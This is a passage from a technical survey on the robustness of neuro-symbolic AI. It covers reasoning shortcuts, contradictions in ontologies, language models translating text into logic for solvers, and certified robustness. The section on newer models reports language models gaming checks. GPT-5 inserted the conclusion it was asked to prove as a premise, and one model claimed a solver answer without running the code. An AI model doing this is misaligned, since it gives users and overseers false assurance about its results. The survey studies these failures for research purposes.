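Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5, and the printed total is 8. The handwriting is unfamiliar, so the network gives the first image a probability of 0.7 of being an 8 and 0.2 of being a 3. It gives the second 0.7 for a 5 and 0.25 for a 0. Its reading, 8 + 5, contradicts the total. The correct repair, 3 + 5, has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, but 8 + 0 has 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. The reasoner therefore selects 8 + 0, which trains the network to read the 5 as a 0. After this training, the reading agrees with the total, so the error signal disappears even though both digits are wrong.

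*Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) shows that training on more varied sums doesn't guarantee a solution to this problem, even though no single misreading would fit them all. The reasoner repairs each example separately, so its repairs can keep reinforcing an error that the examples share. Training may then stop while the rules are still violated. The proof assumes fixed image features and exact updates on the full data. In experiments with trained networks, the standard optimizers SGD and Adam led to different readings from the same starting point and data, which suggests that the outcome can depend on technical choices unrelated to the rules.

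*NeSySpec* (2026) measures how hard it is to locate an error in aircraft specifications that have a single wrong field. A standard method looks for the smallest set of fields that could explain the broken rules, but often several sets are equally small. *NeSySpec* instead uses a learned verifier to infer which field is most likely wrong.

| Source of the errors | Smallest explanation | Smallest explanation, with ideal tie-breaking | *NeSySpec* |
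|---|---|---|---|
| Generated automatically | 36.7% | 62.9% | 74.2% |
| Labelled independently | 30.6% | 45.3% | 59.3% |

These figures show how often each method identified the field that contained the error. Of the 245 independently labelled errors, 70 broke none of the strict rules, so a system that responded only to violations would have missed more than a quarter of them. Most of *NeSySpec*'s lead over ideal tie-breaking comes from those 70. On the other 175, the two performed about equally, because the broken rules had already narrowed the search.

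Some errors are consistent with the rules no matter how many examples the system sees. In one of the tasks in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*, the rules of poker depend only on which cards have the same rank, so a network that reads every king as a queen and every queen as a king still recognizes a pair of kings as a pair. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such errors to symmetries in the rules. For example, if the rule is that each symbol is one step after the last in the cycle 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, the readings still satisfy it when they are all shifted by one step.

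A system that adapts by reducing violations could become more confident in such an error. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) extends the semantic loss to also reward the network for concentrating its probability on few of the valid outputs. This makes predictions clearer when the network has correct labels, but without them it could push a network that was rightly unsure between a 3 and an 8 to commit to whichever reading fits the rules, even if that reading is wrong.

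### Agents and planners

Robots and other agents can also use feedback on whether their actions worked. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) studies WorldCloner, an agent with a symbolic world model. If a door now needs a different key, for example, such an agent can revise its rule about that door and keep the others, whereas retraining a neural world model may damage knowledge that is still correct. But the study concludes that WorldCloner's rules were imperfect and helped only because forgetting had disrupted the agent so badly. It adds that rules for complex continuous movements, such as those of a parallel robot, are hard to learn without prior knowledge.

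*NeSyC* (2025) combines a language model with symbolic tools. When an action fails, it revises its rules about which actions are possible. *NeSyPr* (2025) stores both successful and failed procedures. In a sequence of tasks, it almost never failed a task it had previously completed, and it later succeeded at about 12% of the tasks it had failed. Of two neural methods with added memory, LongMem kept its old skills but did not improve on later tasks, while LM2 improved somewhat but lost some of its earlier performance. *NeSyPr* adapted without calling symbolic tools, so its results don't show that a solver is needed during use.

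Feedback from actions matters because checking a plan against rules can miss nearly every failure. In *NSDL* (2026), a language model describes the scene and a solver turns the description into a plan for several robots. On one benchmark, 271 of 560 plans were incorrect, but the check before execution rejected only one of them. In 55 plans, a robot was supposed to take something from a closed cabinet, and another 24 plans involved objects that didn't exist. The solver had planned correctly from a false description, and its rule check did not compare that description with the scene.

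*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a system that tries to learn from such failures during use. A separate safety inspector gives feedback on the robot's behaviour. The system validates this feedback, then uses it to update both the inspector and the model that decides which safety rules apply. It can also add new rules. Without validation, a single false alarm could become a permanent rule that the planner obeys in every later task.

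## Faulty rules and faulty translation into rules

Most experiments so far used correct rules, such as the rule of addition, and disturbed only the inputs or the training data. But a knowledge base can contain false facts, contradictions or, as the fairness examples showed, prejudice. When a language model translates text into formulas, it can also make mistakes on each new text.

### What one contradiction does

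An ontology is a structured description of a subject. One part defines classes and relations and sets restrictions on them, for example that nobody is both a man and a woman. The other part lists facts about individuals. A classical reasoner combines the two to derive new facts.

Suppose an ontology of family relations contains that restriction, and Robin is listed by mistake as both a man and a woman. A reasoner can then argue as follows:

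1. Robin is a man.
2. Therefore, Robin is a man or Leeds is in France. (An "or" statement is true if either part is.)
3. Robin is a woman, so Robin is not a man.
4. Therefore, Leeds is in France.

The same steps prove any statement and its opposite, so one false entry about Robin makes every answer worthless, including answers about people unconnected to Robin. A reasoner can check for contradictions first, but then somebody has to repair the ontology before the reasoner can safely answer anything.

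Weighted reasoning avoids this by treating each statement as evidence, as the road-sign pipeline KEMLP did with its detectors. For example, "Robin is a man" could have a weight of 1, "Robin is a woman" a weight of 2 and the restriction a weight of 4 (invented numbers). Each possible situation has a probability proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the total weight of the statements that hold in it. "Only a woman" has a total of 6, "only a man" 5, "neither" 4 and "both" 3, which gives probabilities of about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. None of the weighted statements mentions Leeds, so the contradiction does not affect the system's conclusion about where Leeds is. However, the system will choose the false entry if it has the larger weight.

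A learned reasoner represents individuals and classes as numbers and ranks possible answers by how well they fit. A contradiction may shift those numbers, but it doesn't make every statement follow, as it would in classical logic. However, the reasoner can't guarantee that its answers follow from the facts.

### False facts in an ontology

In *NSORN*, Loesch, Singh and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well learned reasoners tolerate false facts. They used ontologies of pizzas, families and universities. The correct answers were everything that Pellet, a classical reasoner, derived from the clean versions.

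They then added three kinds of false facts. Logical noise breaks a restriction, for instance by making one person both a man and a woman. Random noise copies an existing fact but replaces one of its individuals at random. Statistical noise does the same with a replacement that a graph neural network scores as very unlikely. At the highest level, which they call 100% noise, there are as many false facts as original ones.

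The experiments compared two neuro-symbolic reasoners with a neural baseline. OWL2Vec* takes random walks through the ontology and learns from them as a language model learns from sentences. Box2EL represents classes and relations as boxes in an abstract space. The baseline, R-GCN, is a graph neural network that combines information from each individual's neighbours. The table shows how well each method identified an individual's class at 100% noise, using the kind of noise that generally did the most damage in each ontology. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, an average in which the correct answer counts 1 if ranked first, 1/2 if second and 1/10 if tenth.

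| Reasoner | Family, clean | Family, statistical noise | Pizza, clean | Pizza, logical noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL2Vec* | 0.562 | 0.166 | 0.279 | 0.040 |
| Box2EL | 0.299 | 0.110 | 0.114 | 0.036 |
| R-GCN | 0.323 | 0.370 | 0.270 | 0.324 |

Loesch and colleagues conclude that the neural baseline was the most robust in their setup. But R-GCN strangely scored higher with contradictions than without them, and the way they scored the systems may explain this. They added the false facts only to the test set. On the pizza ontology, OWL2Vec* at first ranked 98.0% of the class facts among its top ten answers. As logical noise rose in four equal steps, this share fell to 32.5%, 19.4%, 14.0% and 10.8%, or about 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and 1/9 of its initial value.

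Such a regular pattern would appear if OWL2Vec* still ranked the original facts as well as before, but the scoring added each false fact as another question with the false answer marked correct. In that case, OWL2Vec* would have lost points for rightly ranking false facts low, while R-GCN would have kept its score by accepting them. This is a calculation from the published figures, which Loesch and colleagues interpret differently. Scoring all three systems on the original facts alone would show whether this explanation is right. Until then, the results are weak evidence that neuro-symbolic reasoners tolerate false facts less well than neural ones.

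The benchmark also leaves the definitions and restrictions intact, so it tests false facts but not false rules. A false rule could do more damage than a false fact because it can affect every individual it covers. Loesch and colleagues describe the benchmark as a first step.

### From a sentence to a formula

Logic-LM and SatLM, both from 2023, established the design in which a language model translates text for a solver. Logic-LM can translate a problem into several kinds of logic, each with its own solver. SatLM writes a list of constraints, and a solver tries to satisfy them all.

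Suppose a user writes "delete files older than a year unless flagged", and the computer contains a three-year-old tax return that the user has flagged. The model first chooses predicates, the names for properties such as being old or flagged. It then writes the rule and the facts as formulas. A parser checks that the formulas are well formed, and the solver works out which files to delete. A correct translation of the rule is

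$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Old}(x) \land \neg\,\text{Flagged}(x) \rightarrow \text{Delete}(x)\big),$$

or in words, for every file, if it is old and not flagged, delete it. The table shows what happens to the tax return if the model makes a mistake.

| What the model writes | What happens to the tax return |
|---|---|
| The correct rule | The solver can't derive that it should be deleted, so it stays |
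| The rule with a bracket missing | The parser rejects the formula, and the system can ask for another |
| $\forall x\,(\text{Old}(x) \rightarrow \text{Delete}(x))$ | The solver derives that it should be deleted |
| "Flagged" in the rule but "IsFlagged" in the facts | The result depends on the solver |

In the third row, the model dropped the "unless". The formula is valid and the solver applies it correctly, so nothing in the system indicates an error. In the last row, a solver that assumes anything unstated is false will treat the tax return as unflagged and delete it. A classical prover makes no such assumption, so it can't derive the deletion.

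The model could also write the faulty rule from the third row and correctly add that flagged files must be kept. The tax return must then be both deleted and kept. As in the Robin example, everything follows from the contradiction, so a classical prover could derive that a photo taken yesterday should be deleted too.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, distinguish valid proofs from faithful formalizations, which preserve the meaning of the text. A proof can be valid even if the formalization is not faithful. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) states that parsers and provers can't detect errors of meaning, so the accuracy of the final answer has to be used as a proxy.

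That measure can miss errors too. *LOGICPO* (2025) examined translations that had led to the right answer and found "either-or" sentences translated as a plain "or", which also allows both options to be true. For example, a file might be in either the archive or the bin. Both translations imply that if it isn't in the archive, it is in the bin, but only the correct one implies that if it is in the archive, it isn't in the bin. This resembles a reasoning shortcut because the wrong translation still gives the right answers on the questions tested.

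### Extra sentences and changed premises

Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, compared translation with ordinary reasoning by the same models on 520 short logic problems with yes-or-no answers. In one condition, the model reasoned step by step in words. In another, it translated the problem into formulas for Vampire, a theorem prover. If the formulas didn't parse, the system guessed at random.

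They perturbed the problems by adding irrelevant sentences at the beginning: facts from Wikipedia, truisms such as "True is not false", or logical statements such as "All dresses are clothes". They also negated premises to contradict common sense, for example by changing "all men are mortal" to "all men are immortal", which reversed the correct answer. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini with one added sentence or a changed premise.

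| Version of the problems | Accuracy, reasoning in words | Accuracy, translation and prover | Translations that parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 84% | 98% |
| Wikipedia sentence added | 80% | 82% | 96% |
| Truism added | 82% | 79% | 87% |
| Logical statement added | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Premise negated | 68% | 64% | 99% |

Translation was better on the original problems but worse once the text contained an irrelevant logical statement. Hoppe and colleagues suggest that the model tries to translate such statements because they look like part of the problem, whereas it leaves most Wikipedia sentences untranslated.

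Almost all of this loss comes from formulas that didn't parse. When they did parse, 80% of the answers were right. If the answers in the other 26% of cases were guesses with a 50% chance of being right, overall accuracy should be 0.74 × 0.80 + 0.26 × 0.5, or about 72%, close to the measured 73%. A system can detect these parsing failures and use the model's reasoning in words instead, as Hoppe and colleagues suggest. If that reasoning were as accurate on the failed cases as on the rest, overall accuracy would return to about 80%.

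Negated premises are more dangerous because 99% of the translations parsed and the errors were in their meaning. But part of the 20-point drop may come from the choice of problems. The correct answer was "no" for 340 of the 520 original problems, while the set with negated premises was balanced. The system answers "no" when the prover finds no proof, so a bad translation was more likely to give the right answer by chance on the original set. This would not explain why reasoning in words also became less accurate, unless that method favored "no" too.

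The other six models were Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Gemma-2 (9B and 27B), and Mistral (7B and Small). When a logical statement was added, accuracy averaged over all seven models was 73% for reasoning in words and 61% for translation. Gemma-2 9B wrote formulas that parsed in only 4% of these cases.

LINC lost much less accuracy in the counterfactual tests described earlier. This may be partly because it writes several translations of each problem and combines the results, but those tests also used different problems.

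Rewording a statement without changing its meaning can change the formula a model translates it into. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on close paraphrases of the same statements and found that both the meaning of the formulas and whether they compiled could change. The compilation result is more reliable, because the study assessed meaning with BLEU, which measures how closely two texts match, and formulas with the same meaning can use different names or a different order.

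### Newer models and invented premises

All of these models have since been replaced, and newer ones make far fewer syntax errors. Kim and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which also have successors now, on 303 logic problems. The models had to write both the formulas and the proof in Lean 4, a programming language that checks proofs, and could revise their work up to three times. GPT-5's output compiled in at least 98% of cases. When free to choose their answers, the two models were right on about 86% of the problems from FOLIO, the larger of the two collections.

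Kim and colleagues also told the models which answer to prove, even when it was wrong, to see whether they would distort the formulas to prove it. The models usually reported failure instead. Across all the tests in which a model wrote the formulas and proof together, 124 wrong answers had a valid proof. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, considered the formulas faithful in 95 of these cases. Seven FOLIO problems were themselves faulty, with contradictory premises from which a model could validly prove both answers.

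The judge, Claude, also missed errors. In one problem, it did not flag DeepSeek-R1's translation of "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The 95 may therefore include other mistranslations.

In another test, Kim and colleagues separated the two steps. They first had the model write the formulas, then gave them back and told it to prove the answer without changing them. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases they analysed further, the added premise was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove. A program can detect added premises by comparing the formulas before and after the proof step. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the formulas, but it made its errors when first writing them, and such a comparison can't reveal those.

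One problem required an unstated link between winning at a place and winning the event held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the event, which made the proof trivial. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, failed to find a proof, and then added the conclusion as a premise. (It still reported the answer as uncertain.)

Separating the steps also had a cost. On FOLIO, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 85% to 70% and DeepSeek-R1's from 87% to 76%.

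Models also add premises when they translate legal texts. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found assumptions about harm, and about duties that survive the end of a contract, that were not in the source. In other cases, the model presented a definite answer as the solver's without running the code, which returned "neutral" when it was run. Claude wrote the best code for the Z3 solver of the models tested, but about 25.5% of it contained errors. In some cases, though, the solver found the right answer when the model's own reasoning did not.

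### What repair can and cannot catch

The simplest repair is to return the parser's error message to the model and ask for a new formula. Hoppe and colleagues allowed up to three attempts. For Llama 3.1 70B on problems with a Wikipedia sentence added, specific error messages raised the share of translations that parsed from 78% to 97%, but accuracy fell from 72% to 70%. If the formulas that already parsed stayed the same, the repaired ones were right no more often than the random guesses they replaced. Repaired formulas that were still wrong now parsed, so the system could no longer detect their errors.

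GPT-4o-mini benefited slightly. With a logical statement added, its accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but on the original problems it stayed at 84%.

Hoppe and colleagues also tried warnings about formulas that parse but look suspicious, such as a question that uses a predicate found nowhere in the premises, or two predicates with nearly the same name. These warnings could catch the confusion of "Flagged" with "IsFlagged", but not a dropped "unless", because the shorter rule looks normal. GPT-4o-mini's translations of the original problems triggered 161 warnings, and one round of revision fixed 54 of them. Warnings did not consistently improve accuracy either.

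Repeated translation, as in LINC, reduces errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose the errors are independent. If each translation is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time. But if a sentence is so confusing that each translation is right only 30% of the time, and the wrong ones all give the same answer, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. So if a model usually drops the "unless", the majority vote will usually pick a wrong translation.

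Back-translation turns the formula back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original. The faulty deletion rule would become "delete files older than a year", and a careful reader would notice the missing exception. An automatic similarity score might still be high, since most of the words match. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, point out that the second translation can also preserve an error from the first. For example, if a model translates "either A or B" as a plain "or", and then translates the plain "or" back as "either A or B", the two sentences match but the formula is still wrong. *LOGICPO* used back-translation to compare two systems and found that they preserved meaning about equally well, but this comparison could have missed the "either-or" errors that the paper's manual check had found.

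Clark and Katz therefore check formulas without a language model. Their system analyses the sentence with a hand-built grammar of English and derives the formulas that the grammar permits. There may be several, since "every student read a book" can mean one book for everyone or a different book for each student. Z3 then checks whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to any of them. It looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. For the deletion rule, one such situation is an old, flagged file staying on the computer, which satisfies the correct rule and breaks the faulty one.

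If the system finds an equivalent formula, it certifies the translation. It rejects a translation only after searching every permitted reading, and otherwise abstains. When Clark and Katz used it to filter translations before reasoning, every answer the system gave was correct. But this result excludes the problems on which it abstained, so it doesn't show how often the system is useful.

Feedback from the checker also helped models correct their translations, raising the share of faulty translations repaired from 4.8% to 22.8%. The share rose to 62.6% when the model also saw the closest formula that the grammar permitted. This second gain is less impressive because the system had already derived a formula from the sentence, and the model mainly had to copy it.

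This method could catch the dropped "unless" if the grammar and the conversion to logic both cover the sentence. Its logic has no arithmetic, so it would treat "older than a year" as a single property or relation and could not check whether another program had calculated each file's age correctly. The method also compares one sentence with one formula, so it cannot check a premise that the model added without a source sentence. A system therefore needs a separate check that every formula comes from somewhere in the text.

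## What can be proved about robustness

A failed attack doesn't rule out a better one, and testing every possible image is out of the question. Even if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image could only stay the same, get slightly lighter or get slightly darker, there would be $3^{784}$ images to test, a number with 375 digits. A certificate covers all of them with one proof. If $\hat y(x)$ is the system's answer for the input $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget, the certificate establishes that

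$$\hat y(x') = \hat y(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

Attacks give an upper bound on the share of test images on which a system is robust, and certificates give a lower bound. If the best known attack fails on 90% of the images and certificates exist for 70%, the true share is between 70% and 90%.

### Why exact proofs are so hard

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) studied probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*. An exact proof requires finding the smallest and largest probability that each output can have under attacks within the budget.

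Suppose the possible range of each concept probability is known. If one concept probability changes and the others stay fixed, the output probability changes linearly. Its extremes therefore occur where every concept probability is at one end of its range. With $n$ concept probabilities, there are up to $2^n$ such combinations. An adder for five digits has 50 digit probabilities, so it has about 10¹⁵ combinations. For each one, a computer has to solve a hard counting problem, adding up the probabilities of all the readings that satisfy the rules.

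Manginas and colleagues show that the whole problem is NP^#P-hard. NP^#P is the class of problems whose solutions a computer could check quickly if it could count, in a single step, all the ways to satisfy a logical formula. An NP^#P-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem in that class, so a fast method that always works is very unlikely to exist. This result concerns the worst case, and small systems can still be easy.

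A program can compile the rules once into an arithmetic circuit, a graph of additions, subtractions and multiplications that calculates the output probability from any set of concept probabilities. Compiling may take a long time, but the circuit is quick to use afterwards. Finding the exact minimum and maximum of the output probability for each new input is still NP-hard.

One of the circuits in the study encodes two driving rules. The car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and it must either brake or accelerate, but not both. The probability that its behaviour satisfies the rules is

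$$p_{\text{brake}} + p_{\text{accelerate}}\,(1-p_{\text{red}})(1-p_{\text{car}}).$$

If the networks give braking 0.7, accelerating 0.3, a red light 0.6 and a car in front 0.8, the result is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724.

### Carrying bounds through the rules

Manginas and colleagues avoid the search by accepting looser bounds. Their method uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is guaranteed to contain it. Suppose two pixels have brightness 0.5 and 0.3, and an attacker can change each by 0.01. A unit that computes twice the first minus the second then has a value between 2 × 0.49 − 0.31 = 0.67 and 2 × 0.51 − 0.29 = 0.73. Repeating this layer by layer produces a range for every concept probability. The circuit consists of the same kinds of operations as the network, so existing software for verifying networks can continue the calculation through the rules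 to the answer. (Chen and Zhao's bound for neural probabilistic circuits covers only the second half of this path, since it takes the shift in each attribute as given.)

For example, suppose two images each show a 0 or a 1, and the network gives them probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of being a 1. Under every permitted perturbation, $p_1$ stays between 0.80 and 0.95, and $p_2$ between 0.70 and 0.90. The probability that the sum is 2 is $p_1p_2$, which is at least 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. For the other sums, interval arithmetic gives

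$$P(\text{sum}=1) = p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2 \le 0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.20 \times 0.90 = 0.465,$$

$$P(\text{sum}=0) = (1-p_1)(1-p_2) \le 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.06.$$

The sum 2 is therefore always the most probable, which certifies the answer.

The value 0.465 can't occur, because the first product uses 0.95 for $p_1$ and 0.70 for $p_2$, while the second uses 0.80 and 0.90. Checking all four combinations of end points gives a true maximum of 0.38. The overestimate doesn't affect the certificate here, but it would if the range of $p_1$ started at 0.70 instead of 0.80. The sum 2 would then have a probability of at least 0.49, and interval arithmetic would give the sum 1 an upper bound of 0.555. The certificate would fail even though the true maximum is 0.42 and no attack within the budget could change the answer, so a missing certificate doesn't prove vulnerability.

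### Digits and dashcam pictures

In their first experiment, Manginas and colleagues certified sums of two to six digits. The network recognized 98% of single digits, and each of the 10,000 MNIST test images appeared in one sum. The table shows the share of sums certified at a budget of 0.001. Both methods use interval arithmetic for the network, but for the rules the second searches for the exact extremes.

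| Digits | Sums tested | Certified, intervals throughout | Certified, exact search through the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | about 3,300 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 2,500 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

The exact search gained at most 1.6 percentage points over the interval method and took far longer, although it could use up to 1,024 processor threads and the interval method used one. With six digits, the exact search finished less than 5% of the cases in 72 hours. At a budget of 0.01, it finished none with five or six digits. Marabou, a verifier that gives exact answers, averaged 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone.

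The two columns differ only slightly, so little precision is lost in the rules. The comparison doesn't measure how much is lost in the network, because both methods start from the same loose ranges. With 98% accuracy on single digits, about 96% of sums of two digits should be right, so the share that is both right and robust is between 90.6% and 96%.

The certified shares are close to $0.95^n$ for $n$ digits, the same pattern as the Scallop adders' accuracy under attack. If the method can't certify one of the digits, it usually can't certify the sum.

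The second experiment used 3,143 frames from dashcam videos, about a fifth of them for testing. One network detected red lights and cars in front with 97.2% accuracy, and another chose between braking and accelerating with 96.3% accuracy. Both had six layers and received colour images of 240 × 320 pixels. An image counted as certified if the probability of satisfying the two driving rules stayed above 0.5. The middle column of the table converts the budgets to the usual 255 brightness levels, assuming the networks received brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

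| Budget | Brightness levels | Share certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 0.013 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 0.026 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.00% |

Each image took about 0.09 seconds, which is fast for images of this size. But every budget in the table is smaller than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, because such files store brightness in whole levels. Richards and colleagues attacked digits with a budget of 0.03, 30 times the largest budget here. The networks may well withstand larger perturbations, but this method can't prove it because the bounds from interval arithmetic get looser with every layer.

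Manginas and colleagues suggest tighter bounds and training that makes networks easier to certify. A third remedy is to accept a small risk that the certificate is wrong. For purely neural networks, *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-Based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari et al., 2025) certified budgets up to 3.31 times as large as related methods did, with at least 99% confidence instead of certainty. Even if the budgets at which most dashcam images had certificates grew by that factor, they would still be far below one brightness level.

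The driving certificates guarantee only that the two networks' outputs are consistent with the rules, not that the car reacts correctly to the road. Suppose the light is red, but an attack makes one network assign a probability of only 0.1 to a red light and the other assign 0.9 to accelerating. If the probability of a car in front is also 0.1, the rules hold with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.829, so the image passes the test even though the car drives through the red light.

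If outputs only need to obey a rule, enforcing the rule is simpler than proving that a network obeys it. Renkhoff and colleagues describe safety shields, which either replace an unsafe action after the network chooses it or remove unsafe actions before it chooses. This guarantee holds for perturbations of any size, as does the reachability limit on backdoors when its assumptions hold. But if the shield relies on a network to detect the red light, the guarantee does not cover detection errors, a limitation it shares with the driving certificates.

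### Certificates from random noise

An older approach gets its bounds from noise. Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most frequent answer. A small perturbation moves this cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the frequencies by much. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network detects a concept in a fraction $p$ of the copies. After any perturbation of $L_2$ size $\delta$ or less, the fraction lies between

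$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \delta/\sigma\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \delta/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $p = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.25$, the range is 0.78 to 0.96.

This works for any network, including those too large for interval arithmetic. However, the guarantee covers only the smoothed system, which has to classify many noisy copies of the input for every answer. The guarantee also holds with high confidence rather than certainty, because the frequencies are estimated from a sample.

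Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, combined certification with a Markov logic network, which, like KEMLP, gives each rule a weight. They found that certifying the reasoning step exactly is computationally hard, so they derived bounds for it. Their code, *Sensing Reasoning Pipeline*, covers five tasks, including recognizing road signs, recognizing images of words and extracting information from stock news. They report that the systems with rules had significantly better certified robustness than the best earlier methods.

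Two successors took different approaches to the amount of computation that reasoning requires. CARE, the animal and word recognizer described earlier, uses approximate inference. Zhang and colleagues smooth the whole pipeline, including the reasoning. An error in the approximation can therefore make an answer wrong, but it doesn't invalidate the proof that the answer is stable.

The other successor is *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024). It compiles the rules into circuits, as Manginas and colleagues later did, to avoid both exact Markov logic's exponential computation and the approximation errors. Smoothing gives a range for each detector's output, and a formula converts these ranges into bounds on the final probabilities.

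In their example, an attack makes the main classifier give a speed-limit sign a 0.9 probability of being a stop sign. The octagon detector correctly gives "octagonal" a probability of 0. With a weight of $w$ on the rule that stop signs are octagonal, the corrected probability is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1\,e^{w} + 0.9}.$$

With the weight of 1.5 that Kang and colleagues used in their experiments, the probability of a stop sign is about 0.67. A system with only this rule would still call the sign a stop sign, although they present this case as a correction. The weight would have to exceed 2.2 to reverse the answer. If the attacker could also raise the octagon detector's output to 0.1, the probability at a weight of 1.5 would be about 0.73.

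COLEP uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels rather than a single one. The designer chooses how often the set should contain the right label, here 90% of the time, and uses separate labelled examples to choose the probability threshold for including a label. An attack can make the set miss the right label more often than planned. Kang and colleagues therefore prove a lower limit, which they call certified coverage, on how often the set contains the right label under attack. They also show how to restore the planned 90% by allowing for the worst perturbation when setting the threshold.

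On road signs, CIFAR-10 and animals, COLEP had higher certified coverage than a smoothed network without rules at all three budgets tested, with the largest lead at the largest budget. Kang and colleagues also attacked the complete pipeline, which the main KEMLP tests did not do. But as with CARE, some of the gain may come from the extra attribute networks rather than the rules.

Certified coverage also holds only on average over many inputs, unlike a certificate for one image. These inputs must resemble the labelled examples apart from the attack, so the guarantee could fail in fog or on foreign road signs. Coverage must be judged alongside the size of the sets, because a set that lists every road sign always contains the right one.

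### When the certifier is wrong

A program that applies a correct theorem can still have bugs. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three exploitable flaws in an existing certifier that relies on Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes. If the leading class is 3 points ahead of another, and the gap between them can change by at most 2 points per unit of perturbation, the other class can't overtake it under a perturbation of 1.5 units or less.

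To exploit the first flaw, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit-classification network and doubled those in the next. This left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but made the program calculate bounds that were far too small. The program certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust to perturbations of $L_2$ size up to 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found successful attacks within that limit for 8,682 of the certified images.

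The second flaw made the program certify any output in which all classes had equal scores, at any budget, although the slightest change can break such a tie. The third came from rounding, which turned some very small weights into bounds of zero. The method also approximated its bounds in a way that isn't guaranteed to err on the safe side, so fixing the bugs would not have been enough.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved its code correct with Dafny, a programming language that checks such proofs. The replacement uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors in the certification step, though some floating-point issues remain elsewhere. It handles only simple neural networks without rules.

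Any such error in the network's bounds also affects a neuro-symbolic certificate built on them. In the example with two images, suppose a bug gave 0.80 as the lower limit for $p_1$ when an attack could push $p_1$ down to 0.30. The probability of the certified sum could then fall to 0.21, and the calculation through the rules would not reveal the mistake.

Large verifiers are too complex to prove correct in full. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes an alternative in which the verifier outputs a proof that a much smaller program can check. Researchers first built such a checker for the verifier Marabou in C++, but did not prove it correct. A later version, written in the theorem prover Imandra, uses exact arithmetic and has been proved correct.

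### What a certificate leaves out

A proof about a network is also only one step towards a proof about the machine that uses it. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* gives the example of a car following another that moves at constant speed. If the closing speed is $v$ and the following car can brake at rate $B$, it can avoid a collision as long as the gap is larger than $v^2/2B$. At 10 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, the gap must be larger than 10 metres. A verifier can prove that the network brakes hard enough whenever this condition holds. But the network works with numbers scaled to between −1 and 1, so a second proof has to show that the result still holds in metres and seconds, and a third has to connect the braking to the car's motion. The three proofs together still don't cover the case where the car in front suddenly brakes.

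Most certificates cover single inputs, so they don't show whether a network treats groups unequally. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) shows how to compute guaranteed bounds on how often a network gives each output over a distribution of inputs. These bounds can prove that two groups receive positive predictions at similar rates, but only for the assumed distribution.

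Certificates don't cover changes larger than the budget, even those that look harmless. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, a change about a thousand times larger than the budget of 0.001 in the digit experiment. A backdoor trigger is usually too large as well, so a poisoned network can have valid certificates for all its clean test images. An image that contains the trigger may even have a certificate for the attacker's answer, because a certificate proves that changes within the budget won't alter the answer, not that the answer is correct.

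Incorrect concepts can be as stable under perturbation as correct ones. For example, a network that has learned to classify 1 as 3 and 3 as 1 can still have a valid robustness certificate for their sum, 4.

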